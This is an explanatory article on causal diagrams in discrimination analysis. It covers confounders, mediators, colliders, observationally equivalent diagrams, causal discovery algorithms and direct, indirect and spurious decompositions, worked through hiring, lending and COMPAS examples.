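# Causal diagrams and disagreement about discrimination: confounders, mediators and competing fairness corrections

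## What is a causal diagram, and what are confounders, mediators and colliders?

A causal diagram is a drawing of what causes what. Each variable is a point, called a node, and arrows run from causes to their effects. The method grew out of 1920s statistics, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists now use it to judge which patterns in data reflect causation. Researchers also use it to study how much of a gap between men and women, or between racial groups, is due to sex or race, and by what route.

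Suppose a firm hires a larger share of the men who apply than of the women. A staff representative thinks the interviewers prefer men. The head of recruitment says the interviewers look only at relevant experience, and the men who apply have more of it. Both accept the firm's figures but disagree about what produced them.

Each view fits on a diagram with three nodes: sex (A), experience (M) and the hiring decision (Y). Sex is the protected attribute, meaning the characteristic on which the alleged discrimination is based. The head of recruitment draws A → M → Y. The representative draws the same two arrows and adds a third, A → Y, directly from sex to the decision.

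The head of recruitment makes the stronger claim by leaving out an arrow. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) explains that an arrow only allows for the possibility that one variable influences another, while a missing arrow rules it out. The representative's diagram would therefore still be correct if the interviewers ignored sex, but the head of recruitment's would be wrong if even one of them didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives arrows a stronger meaning, requiring that changing the cause would change the effect at some setting of the other variables. On both accounts, anyone who leaves out an arrow is making a claim about the world and has to defend it.

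The technical name for a causal diagram is directed acyclic graph, or DAG. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Hiring seems to break this rule, since rejection deprives people of experience and lack of experience leads to rejection. Analysts avoid the loop by using separate variables for each period, so that experience in one year affects hiring in the next.

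Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. Suppose the representative is right, and someone adds the interview score to the diagram. If interviewers mark women down and the firm then hires strictly by score, the arrow from sex to hiring disappears, although nothing at the firm has changed. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, point out that claims about direct effects can always be refined in this way. Such refinements don't affect claims about the whole effect of sex on hiring.

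### Three shapes

Any path through a larger diagram consists of three-variable pieces, which come in three shapes. The important feature of each shape is the effect of holding the middle variable fixed, which means comparing only people who have the same value of it.

| Shape | Diagram | Name of the middle variable | Left alone | With the middle variable fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A ← C → Y | Confounder | A and Y go together | The association disappears |
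| Chain | A → M → Y | Mediator | A and Y go together | The association disappears |
| Common effect | A → S ← U | Collider | A and U are unrelated | An association appears |

Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give an everyday example of a common cause. People who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. This is because a higher social position brings both more books and better dental care, while the shelves themselves have no effect on gums. Among people of equal social position, the link between bookshelves and gum disease should disappear.

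Few things cause a person's race or sex, so the definition has to be a little wider for these attributes. A variable counts as a confounder if it affects the outcome and either causes the protected attribute or shares a cause with it. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with COMPAS, a program that courts in Broward County, Florida, have used to predict who will reoffend. They treat a defendant's age as a confounder and join it to race with a two-headed arrow, which stands for some unrecorded common cause. If non-white defendants are younger on average, and the program gives younger defendants higher risk scores, the scores will show a racial gap that is not an effect of race. Comparing defendants of the same age removes that part of the gap.

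In a chain, the middle variable is called a mediator because it passes the effect of the first variable on to the last. Bashir and colleagues suggest that social position affects gum disease partly through what people know about oral hygiene, which would make that knowledge a mediator. The standard case in discrimination law is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which an employer required a high-school diploma. Race affected a person's chance of getting a diploma, and the diploma affected who got the job. An analyst who compared only applicants with diplomas would miss the effect that the plaintiffs complained about, which ran from race through the diploma to the job.

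The first two rows of the table have the same entries in their last two columns. A confounder and a mediator can produce the same patterns in the data, which is one reason several diagrams can fit one dataset.

A collider is a variable that two others both affect, and holding it fixed can create an association between those two rather than remove one. *A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* describes a psychologist who finds that, among Hollywood actors, the better-looking ones have less talent. The two traits may be unrelated in the general population. But an actor needs unusual looks or unusual talent to become famous, so a famous actor without the looks probably has the talent. The psychologist held fame, the collider, fixed by studying only famous actors.

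Police records have the same problem. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) point out that these records cover only people whom officers decided to stop. If officers need less reason to stop a black civilian than a white one, the white people in the records will tend to be those who posed more of a threat. Officers may then use force on both groups at similar rates, and the records will seem to show equal treatment. When Knox and colleagues corrected for this in data from New York, the estimated share of force against black and Hispanic civilians that was discriminatory rose nearly fourfold. Their correction relies on assumptions, and they warn that some of these are hard to verify.

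It is therefore a mistake to control for every available variable. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that failing to control for a confounder and controlling for a collider are both errors. Some variables are both mediators and colliders. A police stop is a mediator because race affects who gets stopped and only a stop can lead to a search. It is also a collider because both race and suspicious behaviour lead to stops. Traag and Waltman show that if the other cause of such a variable is unmeasured, an analyst has no straightforward way to isolate the direct effect. Controlling for the variable opens a non-causal path, but without that control the estimate includes the indirect effect.

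Much applied work sorts the variables into groups instead of drawing the full diagram. Plečko and Bareinboim's template, the standard fairness model, has the protected attribute, the outcome, a group of confounders and a group of mediators. *PopResume* (2026) applies it to AI systems that screen résumés. The hiring diagram in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) treats age as a confounder and treats education, relevant experience and interview score as mediators, in that order, on the path to the decision.

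It is not always obvious whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder. Traag and Waltman discuss redlining, the American practice of refusing insurance and other services to whole districts. They consider the possibility that race determined where people could live, which would make neighbourhood a mediator.

### Observing and intervening

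Data on who got hired are observations, whereas causal questions are about what would happen if something were different. The two are written differently: P(Y | A=a) is the probability of the outcome Y among people who have A=a, while P(Y | do(A=a)) is the probability of Y if an outside intervention set A to a for everyone.

Setting a variable in this way is called an intervention. It overrides the variable's usual causes and leaves all other mechanisms alone, so on the diagram it erases every arrow pointing into the variable. The assumption that one mechanism can change without disturbing the rest is called modularity. For example, seeing a wall of books in someone's home is a reason to expect healthy gums, because it is a clue to social position, but delivering the books to that home would not improve anyone's gums. The probability of healthy gums given that we see the books differs from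 the probability given that we put them there, because social position is a common cause of owning books and having healthy gums. In a randomised trial, the two probabilities are equal because a coin toss, rather than anything about the patient, decides who gets the treatment.

Researchers cannot randomly assign a person's sex, and Plečko and Bareinboim accept that no one means do(A=a) literally when A is a protected attribute. They treat it as a hypothetical question that has a definite answer once the model is complete. Some scholars object to treating race or sex as a cause at all.

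### Total, direct, indirect and spurious

With this notation a gap between groups divides into parts. Let a₀ stand for male and a₁ for female, and let Y be 1 for a hire and 0 for a rejection, so that the average E[Y] is the share of applicants hired. The total effect is the change in the outcome if the protected attribute changed and everything downstream of it responded:

Total effect = E[Y | do(A=a₁)] − E[Y | do(A=a₀)]

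The other two effects need a more awkward kind of hypothetical. Write M(a₀) for the experience an applicant would have had as a man, and Y(a₁, M(a₀)) for the decision on that applicant as a woman with a man's experience. The direct effect is the part that does not pass through the mediators on the diagram:

Direct effect = E[Y(a₁, M(a₀))] − E[Y(a₀, M(a₀))]

The indirect effect is the part that does. Here the applicant's sex stays put, and experience moves to what it would have been for a woman:

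Indirect effect = E[Y(a₀, M(a₁))] − E[Y(a₀, M(a₀))]

Whatever remains of the observed gap is spurious association, which comes from common causes and not from any effect of the attribute:

Spurious association = (E[Y | A=a₁] − E[Y | A=a₀]) − Total effect

The formulas for the direct and indirect effects come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who explains both effects using hiring in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). The direct effect is how much the hiring of men would change if employers were told to treat men's applications as if they came from women. The indirect effect is how much it would change if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

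Pearl's direct effect holds each person's mediator at the level it would naturally have had. An analyst can instead fix the mediator at one level for everybody, which may give a different answer. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Without the drug, the patient takes no aspirin, and at that level the drug has no direct effect. If the patient takes aspirin regardless, the drug does have a direct effect.

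The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not always in other models. For example, if an employer gives men more credit than women for the same experience, some of the gap arises from the direct and indirect routes together and can't be attributed to either alone.

Averages can also hide direct effects that run in opposite directions. Plečko and Bareinboim construct an example of a start-up that disfavours women among its younger applicants and men among its older ones. The two effects cancel over the whole pool, so the average direct effect is zero even though the firm takes sex into account in every decision. A nonzero direct effect is evidence that the attribute influences decisions directly, provided the diagram is right, but a zero effect does not rule out that influence.

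### From "because of race" to a causal question

Lawyers drew a similar distinction long before it appeared on causal diagrams. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination is applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage, without a good enough reason. The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct path and disparate impact to the indirect and spurious paths, with an exception for practices that the business needs. The diploma rule in Griggs did not qualify for this exception because the court found that the company's work did not require it. The match is rough, though. An employer who screens by address to keep black applicants out has committed disparate treatment under American law, even though race affects the decision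 through a mediator, address, on the diagram.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American statute on job discrimination, forbids employers to act against a person "because of" race, sex and certain other characteristics. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), a federal appeals court explained that phrase in terms a statistician can use. Bethlehem Steel had dismissed Cathy Carson, a white employee, during her probationary period. Her supervisor and her replacement were also white, but she claimed that race was the reason and that a black co-worker should have been dismissed instead. In FindLaw's text of the opinion, the court says that the central question in any job discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and "everything else had remained the same".

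The court supported this with the example of an employer that keeps white workers who rank in the top half of its staff, but black workers only if they rank in the top quarter. A black worker who ranks between the two cutoffs loses a job that a white worker with the same ranking would keep. The judges wrote that this is race discrimination, and that the employer cannot undo it by later hiring another black worker. The race of Carson's replacement therefore did not settle her case. She still lost, because she had not produced enough evidence to dispute the company's account that she was a mediocre employee who got on badly with her colleagues.

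Pearl used the court's wording, which he took from a 1997 article by the statistician Joseph Gastwirth, as a guide to what "direct effect" should mean. The test is whether the decision would change if the applicant's sex were different and the qualifications stayed the same. His formula is a literal translation of that test. He argued that lawsuits over hiring are about whether sex influences the decision directly, not about how sex affects qualifications or how qualifications affect hiring.

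This is a persuasive account of disparate treatment, but it is too narrow for discrimination law as a whole, since the plaintiffs in Griggs won a case about an indirect effect. Pearl also writes that defendants must prove the absence of a direct influence, whereas in Carson the employee had to give the court reason to suspect one. Disparate impact also has a causal test, but the cause it concerns is a particular practice. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a 2015 Supreme Court housing case for the rule that plaintiffs must connect the disparity to that practice.

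The judges in Carson never had to define "everything else". Leaving it undefined may do little harm in a case about one dismissal, where there is a personnel file to read. But someone analysing thousands of hiring records has to decide whether the phrase includes age, experience, the interview score or the applicant's address, and each choice commits them to a view of what sex or race had already affected before the employer decided.

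## How can the same data fit different diagrams?

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans. Some belong to a religious minority, and their city has a northern and a southern district. The bank's records show the following:

| Religion | District | Applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | North | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| Minority | South | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Majority | North | 200 | 100 (50%) |
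| Majority | South | 400 | 280 (70%) |

Two analysts study these records. Both think religion (A) and district (Z) may affect approval (Y), so both draw A → Y and Z → Y. One believes people settle in a district because of their religion, and draws A → Z. The other believes people take up the religion of the district they grow up in, and draws Z → A. District is therefore a mediator in the first diagram and a confounder in the second.

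Each diagram gives a way to calculate the probability of any combination of values, taking causes before their effects. With district as a mediator, the calculation is:

P(a, z, y) = P(a) × P(z | a) × P(y | a, z)

With district as a confounder, it is:

P(a, z, y) = P(z) × P(a | z) × P(y | a, z)

In the table, 120 of the 1,000 applicants belong to the minority, live in the north and get a loan, and both diagrams reproduce that share of 0.12. The mediator diagram gives 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.12, because 40% of applicants belong to the minority, 75% of those live in the north, and the bank approves 40% of those. The confounder diagram gives 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.12, because 50% of applicants live in the north, 60% of those belong to the minority, and the bank again approves 40% of those.

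The two calculations would agree whatever the records contained, because in both the first two terms multiply to P(a, z), the share of applicants with that religion and district, and the last term is the same. Diagrams like these are observationally equivalent, meaning that analysts cannot distinguish them using any amount of passively collected data on the same variables. Yet the two analysts will disagree about how much religion affects approval, because the influence of district is part of the effect of religion only in the mediator diagram.

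### Which diagrams can data separate?

Verma and Pearl (1990) gave a general rule in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*. Two diagrams are equivalent if they have arrows between the same pairs of variables, whichever way the arrows point, and the same unshielded colliders. An unshielded collider is a collider whose two causes have no arrow between them.

Data can distinguish a collider from a mediator or a confounder because holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes, whereas holding a mediator or a confounder fixed removes one. But if an arrow also joins the collider's two causes, they are associated anyway, and this difference no longer shows in the data.

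The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of three variables. If X and Z are associated but become independent once Y is fixed, three diagrams fit: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. If X and Z are independent but become associated once Y is fixed, only X → Y ← Z fits.

In the bank's diagrams, an arrow connects every pair of variables, so no collider is unshielded. There are six ways to draw these three arrows without making a loop, and all six diagrams are equivalent, including those in which getting a loan causes a person's religion. Removing the direct arrow from religion to approval would not settle the dispute about district, because A → Z → Y and A ← Z → Y are also equivalent.

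### One table, opposite conclusions

The choice between equivalent diagrams can reverse a conclusion. Lindley and Novick showed this in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1981) by applying one set of numbers to two stories. In the medical story, 40 patients receive a treatment and 40 do not. In the farming story, the same numbers describe white and black varieties of a plant, and high yield replaces recovery as the outcome.

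| | Treatment (white variety) | Control (black variety) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (all plants) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Men (tall plants) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women (short plants) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

Treated patients recover more often than untreated patients overall, but less often among men and among women separately. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Three-quarters of the treated patients are men, who recover more often with or without the treatment. Lindley and Novick would withhold the treatment, even from a patient whose sex the doctor did not know. If half of future patients are men, the recovery rate should be 40% with the treatment and 50% without it.

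In the farming story, Lindley and Novick would plant the white variety. White plants more often grow tall, and tall plants more often give a high yield. The farmer chooses the seed but not the height, so the farmer should use the overall figures. In causal terms, sex is a confounder in the medical story and height is a mediator in the farming story. Lindley and Novick concluded that no single method of analysis could be right for the table.

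They avoided the word "cause" because they thought nobody had defined it well enough. They asked instead whether a new patient or plant could be treated as the same kind as those in the table. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, notes that educators have since begun to use the paradox to show why statistical reasoning is not enough without causal reasoning.

The bank's loan data could have the same numbers. Members of one religion would then get loans more often overall but less often within each district. Whether their religion raised or lowered their chances through all routes combined would depend on whether district was a mediator or a confounder.

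How the data were collected also matters. In *Comment*, Christensen (2014) points out that the group sizes in the table are all multiples of ten, which suggests that a researcher chose them in advance. If the researcher chose to sample 30 tall white plants and 10 short ones, the overall yield would partly reflect that choice, and a farmer could not rely on it.

### Facts from outside the data

Time order is often the easiest way to choose between equivalent diagrams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem of Pearl's that the data determine every arrow if the analyst knows the order in which the variables arose, the diagram omits no common causes, and some technical conditions hold. The analyst goes through the variables in order, treats all earlier ones as possible causes, and drops those that make no difference. Knowing the order helps a great deal with sex at birth,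 because nobody's later education, job or address can have caused it.

An experiment can also distinguish the diagrams. Suppose the city used a lottery to send some families north and others south. The two groups would slowly come to differ in religion if living in a district changes people's religion, but not if religion only influences where people choose to live. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) treats an experiment as an extra variable with an arrow into whatever the experimenter changed. That variable can form an unshielded collider in one diagram but not the other, in which case the diagrams are no longer equivalent.

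Knowing how an institution works may rule out an arrow. If the bank's staff never learn an applicant's religion, religion cannot affect their decision directly. But the approval rate for the minority is ten percentage points lower in both districts, so something missing from the records, such as credit history, would have to explain the difference.

These sources of knowledge often can't establish the direction of influence for attributes that can change during life. People may convert to marry, or move to be near a place of worship. A disability can cause someone to lose a job, and dangerous work can cause a disability. Marital status and income can each affect the other. Dated records help, but the influence may run both ways over many years.

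Race raises a different difficulty. A family's wealth and neighbourhood may predate a child's birth, so the child's race did not cause them. They don't cause the child's race either, but the child's race and the family's circumstances both depend on the parents' race. Two analysts could agree on when everything happened and still draw different diagrams. One who dates race from the child's birth will draw parental wealth as a confounder, while one who thinks of race as something that has affected the family for generations may draw that wealth as a mediator.

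### How algorithms draw diagrams

Causal discovery algorithms look for the diagrams that best fit a dataset. Three variables allow 25 diagrams and five allow 29,281. The number grows faster than exponentially, as *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes, so most algorithms take shortcuts instead of checking every diagram.

One of the best known is PC, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It resembles a procedure that Verma and Pearl outlined in 1990:

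1. For each pair of variables, search for other variables that make the pair independent when held fixed. If there are none, join the pair with a line.
2. Find pairs that have no line between them but share a neighbour. If holding the neighbour fixed makes such a pair dependent, the neighbour is a collider, so point both lines at it.
3. Give a direction to any other line that would create a loop or a new unshielded collider if it pointed the other way. Leave the remaining lines undirected.

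GES (greedy equivalence search) instead scores diagrams, rewarding a good fit and penalising extra arrows. FCI (fast causal inference) works much like PC but allows for unrecorded common causes, so it leaves more of the diagram unsettled.

All these methods assume that effects don't happen to cancel out. Suppose being a woman raised an applicant's chances by one route and lowered them equally by another. PC would find no association between sex and hiring, so it would leave out the arrow between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that exact cancellation is very unlikely in linear models, but in a small sample a near-cancellation can look the same as an exact one.

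Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, tested the algorithms on 100,000 simulated records from a diagram with six variables and seven arrows. PC, FCI and GES all found the seven connections and directed four of them correctly. They left the other three undirected, and a larger sample could not have changed that. Knowing that one variable came before another would have determined the direction of two of the three.

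A fourth algorithm, LiNGAM, can direct every arrow if effects are linear and the random variation in the data does not follow a bell curve. In the same test, it succeeded with uniform variation and failed with bell-shaped variation. LiNGAM is of limited use in research on discrimination, where race, sex and hiring decisions are categories rather than continuous quantities. Binkytė and colleagues could not apply it to either of the real datasets described below.

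### When algorithms disagree about discrimination

Two diagrams of the same data may differ because the direction of an arrow is unsettled, because important variables are missing, or because an algorithm or a small sample has produced an error. More data of the same kind can help only with errors of the last kind.

Changing the direction of one arrow reversed a finding about COMPAS, the Florida dataset on reoffending. Binkytė and colleagues used five variables and required the algorithms to place race, sex and age before prior convictions, and prior convictions before reoffending. This left the order of race and age open, and the PC algorithm did not direct the line between them, so they calculated the results with the arrow pointing each way. They counted effects of race through age or sex as indirect discrimination, and effects through prior convictions as legitimate.

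Indirect discrimination against non-white defendants came to 0.096, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the diagram had arrows from race to both age and sex. A diagram with the arrow between race and age reversed fit the data equally well but gave a figure of −0.064, which would mean discrimination in their favour.

An arrow between race and age is not believable in either direction if taken literally, since neither determines the other. Plečko and Bareinboim's two-headed arrow, which stands for an unrecorded common cause, makes more sense. Treating both age and sex as confounders, as the FCI diagram does, reduces this kind of indirect discrimination to zero. It also gives a total effect of 0.050, compared with 0.125 when there are no confounders. "Discrimination" is a loose term for any of these figures, because the outcome was reoffending, not a court's decision.

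When variables are missing, even more diagrams can fit the same data. The pattern that normally identifies X → Y ← Z also fits a diagram in which one hidden variable causes X and Y and another causes Y and Z. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with UCI Adult, a public dataset that researchers use to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. The dataset has no direct measure of inherited wealth, unequal access to education or discrimination by employers.

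Zanna and colleagues ran three algorithms on the same variables. PC drew a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect routes through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES also drew a direct arrow from sex to salary, but no directed path from race to salary. FCI left most of the diagram unresolved, and only marital status, of the four attributes they examined, had a fully directed path to salary. They do not consider the three diagrams equally credible, and they warn that the absence of a path from race in one diagram does not show that race has no effect.

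FCI is more cautious than PC and GES because it allows for hidden causes. PC and GES both assume there are no hidden causes, and with enough suitable data they should reach the same set of equivalent diagrams, as they did in the simulated test. But on the COMPAS data, PC drew a direct arrow from race to reoffending and GES did not. Their treatment of hidden causes can't explain this difference, and neither can observational equivalence, because equivalent diagrams connect the same pairs of variables. Either the data violated the algorithms' assumptions or at least one algorithm made a mistake.

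Results on the Adult data are another sign of error. Binkytė and colleagues had run PC, FCI and GES on the same dataset, and none produced a direct arrow from sex to income. Their analysis imposed a time order and used fewer variables, omitting race among others. But PC has more opportunities to remove a connection when there are more variables, so one would expect the later study to find fewer direct arrows, not more. Differences in settings or in how each team coded the data may also have contributed.

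*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) compared PC, GES and a third algorithm, SIMY, by how often their diagrams generated data resembling the original. Their success varied considerably between datasets.

Small samples make errors more likely. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compared an expert's diagram of heart failure with the diagrams four algorithms produced from the records of 299 patients. Of the expert's 27 connections, PC and FCI each found seven, GES found six and a version of LiNGAM found ten.

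The researchers then estimated the effect of sex on the risk of death. The direct effect was −6.88% using the expert's diagram and +3.17% using FCI's, while the indirect effect changed from −4.48% to +5.03%. These reversals are weak evidence, because the standard deviations for the expert's diagram were above 39%. The variables' roles changed more clearly. On the FCI diagram, ejection fraction (a measure of how well the heart pumps) was the only remaining mediator, and the contribution of every other variable moved from the indirect effect to spurious association.

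Diabetes and smoking cannot cause a patient's sex, so this probably reflects the connections that FCI missed. The expert's diagram is not a reliable standard either, because it relied on one specialist and the medical literature, and it contained loops, which a causal diagram should not have.

Language models can propose diagrams from general knowledge without seeing any data. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the names and descriptions of 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease. They ran three prompting methods five times each. In the reference diagram, sex affects the score on a cognitive test only through brain volume. The researchers estimated this effect at −0.572 from 100 simulated records, then re-estimated it using each of the model's diagrams.

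Only three of the 15 diagrams led to the same conclusion as the reference. Eleven led to a finding of no effect, and one to an effect in the opposite direction. One prompting method asked the model to propose several complete diagrams, merge them and then edit the result. It produced the most accurate diagrams overall but failed on this question in all five runs. In four runs the merged diagram had an arrow from sex to another variable, but in three of those the model deleted every such arrow when told to remove weakly justified ones.

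The study covered one pathway and one model, so it gives little indication of how stronger models would do. But it shows why a good overall score is not enough. A diagram without the arrow from sex to brain volume is missing only one of the reference diagram's 19 arrows, yet it leaves out the whole effect of sex on the test score.

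## Why does redrawing a confounder as a mediator change the measured discrimination?

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 job applications, half from people of a city's majority religion (A=0) and half from people of a minority religion (A=1). The city has a richer district with good schools and a poorer district with worse ones. Z is 1 for applicants who grew up in the richer district and 0 for the others.

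| Religion | Childhood district | Applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Richer (Z=1) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| Majority | Poorer (Z=0) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Minority | Richer (Z=1) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Minority | Poorer (Z=0) | 300 | 60 (20%) |

The firm hires 270 of the 500 majority applicants (54%) and 160 of the 500 minority applicants (32%), a gap of 22 percentage points. Within each district, the hiring rate is 10 points lower for minority applicants than for majority applicants. Minority applicants are also much more likely to come from the poorer district, where the hiring rate is lower for both groups.

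A housing researcher and a sociologist disagree about why so many members of the religious minority grew up in the poorer district. The housing researcher thinks landlords in the richer district turned minority families away, and so draws an arrow from religion to district (A → Z → Y). The sociologist thinks the minority's congregations are mostly in the poorer district and convert people who grow up near them, and so draws the arrow from district to religion (A ← Z → Y). Both also draw an arrow from religion to hiring. The two diagrams are observationally equivalent, so no one can tell from the firm's records which is right.

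### One subtraction with two names

In the housing researcher's diagram, nothing causes religion, so the observed hiring rates are also the rates we would see if we set everyone's religion. The total effect is therefore 32 − 54 = −22 points, where the minus sign means the minority is worse off.

To find the direct effect, the housing researcher works out how minority applicants would do if they came from the two districts in the majority's proportions, which are 80% and 20%:

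0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44, and 44 − 54 = −10

For the indirect effect, religion stays at majority and the districts change to the minority's proportions, 40% and 60%:

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42, and 42 − 54 = −12

On the sociologist's diagram, changing someone's religion would not change where they grew up. The calculation therefore uses the proportions in the whole pool of applicants, 60% of whom come from the richer district:

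If all belonged to the minority: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38

If all belonged to the majority: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48

The total effect is 38 − 48 = −10 points. The other 12 points of the gap are spurious association.

| Size in percentage points | District as mediator | District as confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 22 | 10 |
| Direct effect | 10 | 10 |
| Indirect effect | 12 | 0 |
| Spurious association | 0 | 12 |

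Both researchers adjusted for district by comparing people of different religions from the same district and then averaging over the districts. A regression of hiring on religion and district would give both the same coefficient, −10 points. In the sociologist's diagram, the adjustment removes a distortion and leaves the whole effect of religion, but in the housing researcher's diagram it removes more than half of that effect.

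The averages used different weights, but this made no difference because the penalty for belonging to the minority is 10 points in both districts. If the penalty were 15 points in the richer district and 5 in the poorer one, the housing researcher's direct effect would be 13 points and the sociologist's total effect would be 11.

### From an effect to a verdict

To measure discrimination, both researchers still need a norm, meaning a rule about which parts of the gap count as discriminatory. The housing researcher has to decide whether the causal route through district is a permissible (non-discriminatory) path. The sociologist has to decide whether a disadvantage that religion did not cause can count as religious discrimination.

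| | The 12 points linked to district count | They do not count |
|---|---|---|
| District is a mediator | 22 points, because the path through district is impermissible | 10 points, because the path is permissible |
| District is a confounder | 22 points, because inherited disadvantage counts whatever its source | 10 points, because spurious gaps are not discrimination |

Each diagram is compatible with both answers, so the two researchers could agree on the diagram and still disagree about discrimination. They may still disagree if they share a norm but use different diagrams. For example, if both count whatever religion causes as discrimination, the discriminatory gap is 22 points on one diagram and 10 on the other.

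Some simpler norms give the same number on both diagrams. Anyone who counts only the direct effect gets 10 points, and anyone who thinks the two groups should have equal hiring rates gets 22. The direction of the arrow matters to people with a view between these two, who would count some effects of religion that arose outside the firm but not everything that is merely correlated with religion.

People can also agree on a number for different reasons. The sociologist might say 10 points because they believe religion did not cause the difference in districts, and the housing researcher might say 10 because they think it is fair to hire for good schooling. If old letting records then proved that landlords had refused minority families, the sociologist would have to redraw the arrow and might move to 22, while the housing researcher, who already believed this, would stay at 10. If evidence instead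 showed that the job did not need good schooling, the housing researcher could move to 22 while the sociologist stayed at 10.

### Sorting many variables

Real datasets contain many variables besides religion and district. In the standard fairness model, Plečko and Bareinboim sort them into confounders and mediators. The confounders can affect both the mediators and the outcome.

An analyst who uses this template does not have to draw the arrows inside each group, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the direction of those arrows does not change the average direct, indirect and spurious effects. Two analysts can therefore disagree about whether education affects marital status or the reverse and still get the same results, as long as both treat the two variables as mediators. Their results will usually differ if one of them moves a variable from one group to the other.

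Two papers on intensive care probably disagree about whether patients' prior health is a confounder or a mediator. *Mind the Gap* (2024) lists chronic health status, along with age and sex, as a confounder between race and patients' outcomes. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025), which uses Australian and American data, instead attributes part of the indirect effect of race or ethnicity to patients' worse health before they fell ill. Outcome differences that arise from poor health before admission therefore count as spurious association in the first analysis and as an effect of race in the second.

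*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* also treats socioeconomic status as a confounder, and finds that age, sex and socioeconomic status together gave minority patients some protection. A researcher who thinks racial discrimination lowers people's incomes would treat socioeconomic status as a mediator, and its contribution would then count as part of the effect of race.

### Three steps from one hiring rate to the other

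Plečko and Bareinboim divide a gap by going from one group's actual rate to the other's in three steps. Applied to the firm, their method gives these hiring rates:

| Applicants | District as mediator | District as confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants as they are | 54% | 54% |
| Majority applicants, if the firm treated them as minority members but their mediators stayed the same | 44% | 44% |
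| Majority applicants, if they had belonged to the minority and their mediators had changed accordingly | 32% | 44% |
| Minority applicants as they are | 32% | 32% |

The drops between successive rows are the direct effect, the indirect effect and the spurious association, in that order. Only the third row depends on the diagram. If district is a mediator, majority applicants would more often have grown up in the poorer district had they belonged to the minority, so their rate falls to 32%. If district is a confounder, belonging to the minority would not have changed where they grew up, so the rate stays at 44%. The 12-point drop from 44% to 32% is therefore an indirect effect on the first diagram and spurious association on the second.

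As a formula, with DE, IE and SE for the direct, indirect and spurious parts, the decomposition is:

P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0) = DE − IE − SE

The formula has minus signs because Plečko and Bareinboim measure the direct effect as a change from majority to minority, and the other two parts in the opposite direction. The formula gives −22 = −10 − 12 − 0 with district as a mediator, and −22 = −10 − 0 − 12 with district as a confounder. Unlike the direct and indirect effects as Pearl defined them, these parts always add up to the gap, because each step starts where the previous one ended. Their sizes can still depend on whether the direct or the indirect step comes first, so Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two orders.

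Their formula for the direct effect has a useful property. Let v stand for any combination of values of all the confounders and mediators. In the absence of hidden common causes, the formula amounts to:

DE = Σ [P(Y=1 | A=1, v) − P(Y=1 | A=0, v)] × P(v | A=0)

The formula sums over every combination v, regardless of which variables in v are confounders and which are mediators. Analysts who use the same variables will therefore get the same direct effect among majority applicants however they sort them. The sorting affects only the indirect and spurious parts. The formula weights each combination by how common it is among majority applicants because it measures the direct effect in that group. In the variation with penalties of 15 and 5 points, the direct effect is 13 points on both diagrams.

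Plečko and Bareinboim analyse 2018 census data in which male US government employees earn about $14,000 a year more than female ones. They report a direct part of $9,980, an indirect part of $5,126 and a spurious part of −$1,675, which comes from age, race and nationality. Their formula for averaged effects adds the direct and indirect parts and subtracts the spurious part, which gives a total of about $16,800. Adding the −$1,675 instead gives about $13,400, much closer to the actual gap. The printed sign of the spurious part is therefore probably wrong, in which case age, race and nationality narrow the pay gap rather than widen it.

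### The COMPAS gap

Plečko and Bareinboim also apply the standard fairness model to COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending in Broward County. They report that COMPAS was nine percentage points more likely to classify non-white defendants as high-risk than white ones. Their confounders are age and sex, and their mediators are the numbers of juvenile and prior offences and the seriousness of the current charge. *Technical Report* (2026), a recent analysis of the same data, also places age at the start of the diagram and prior offences in the middle.

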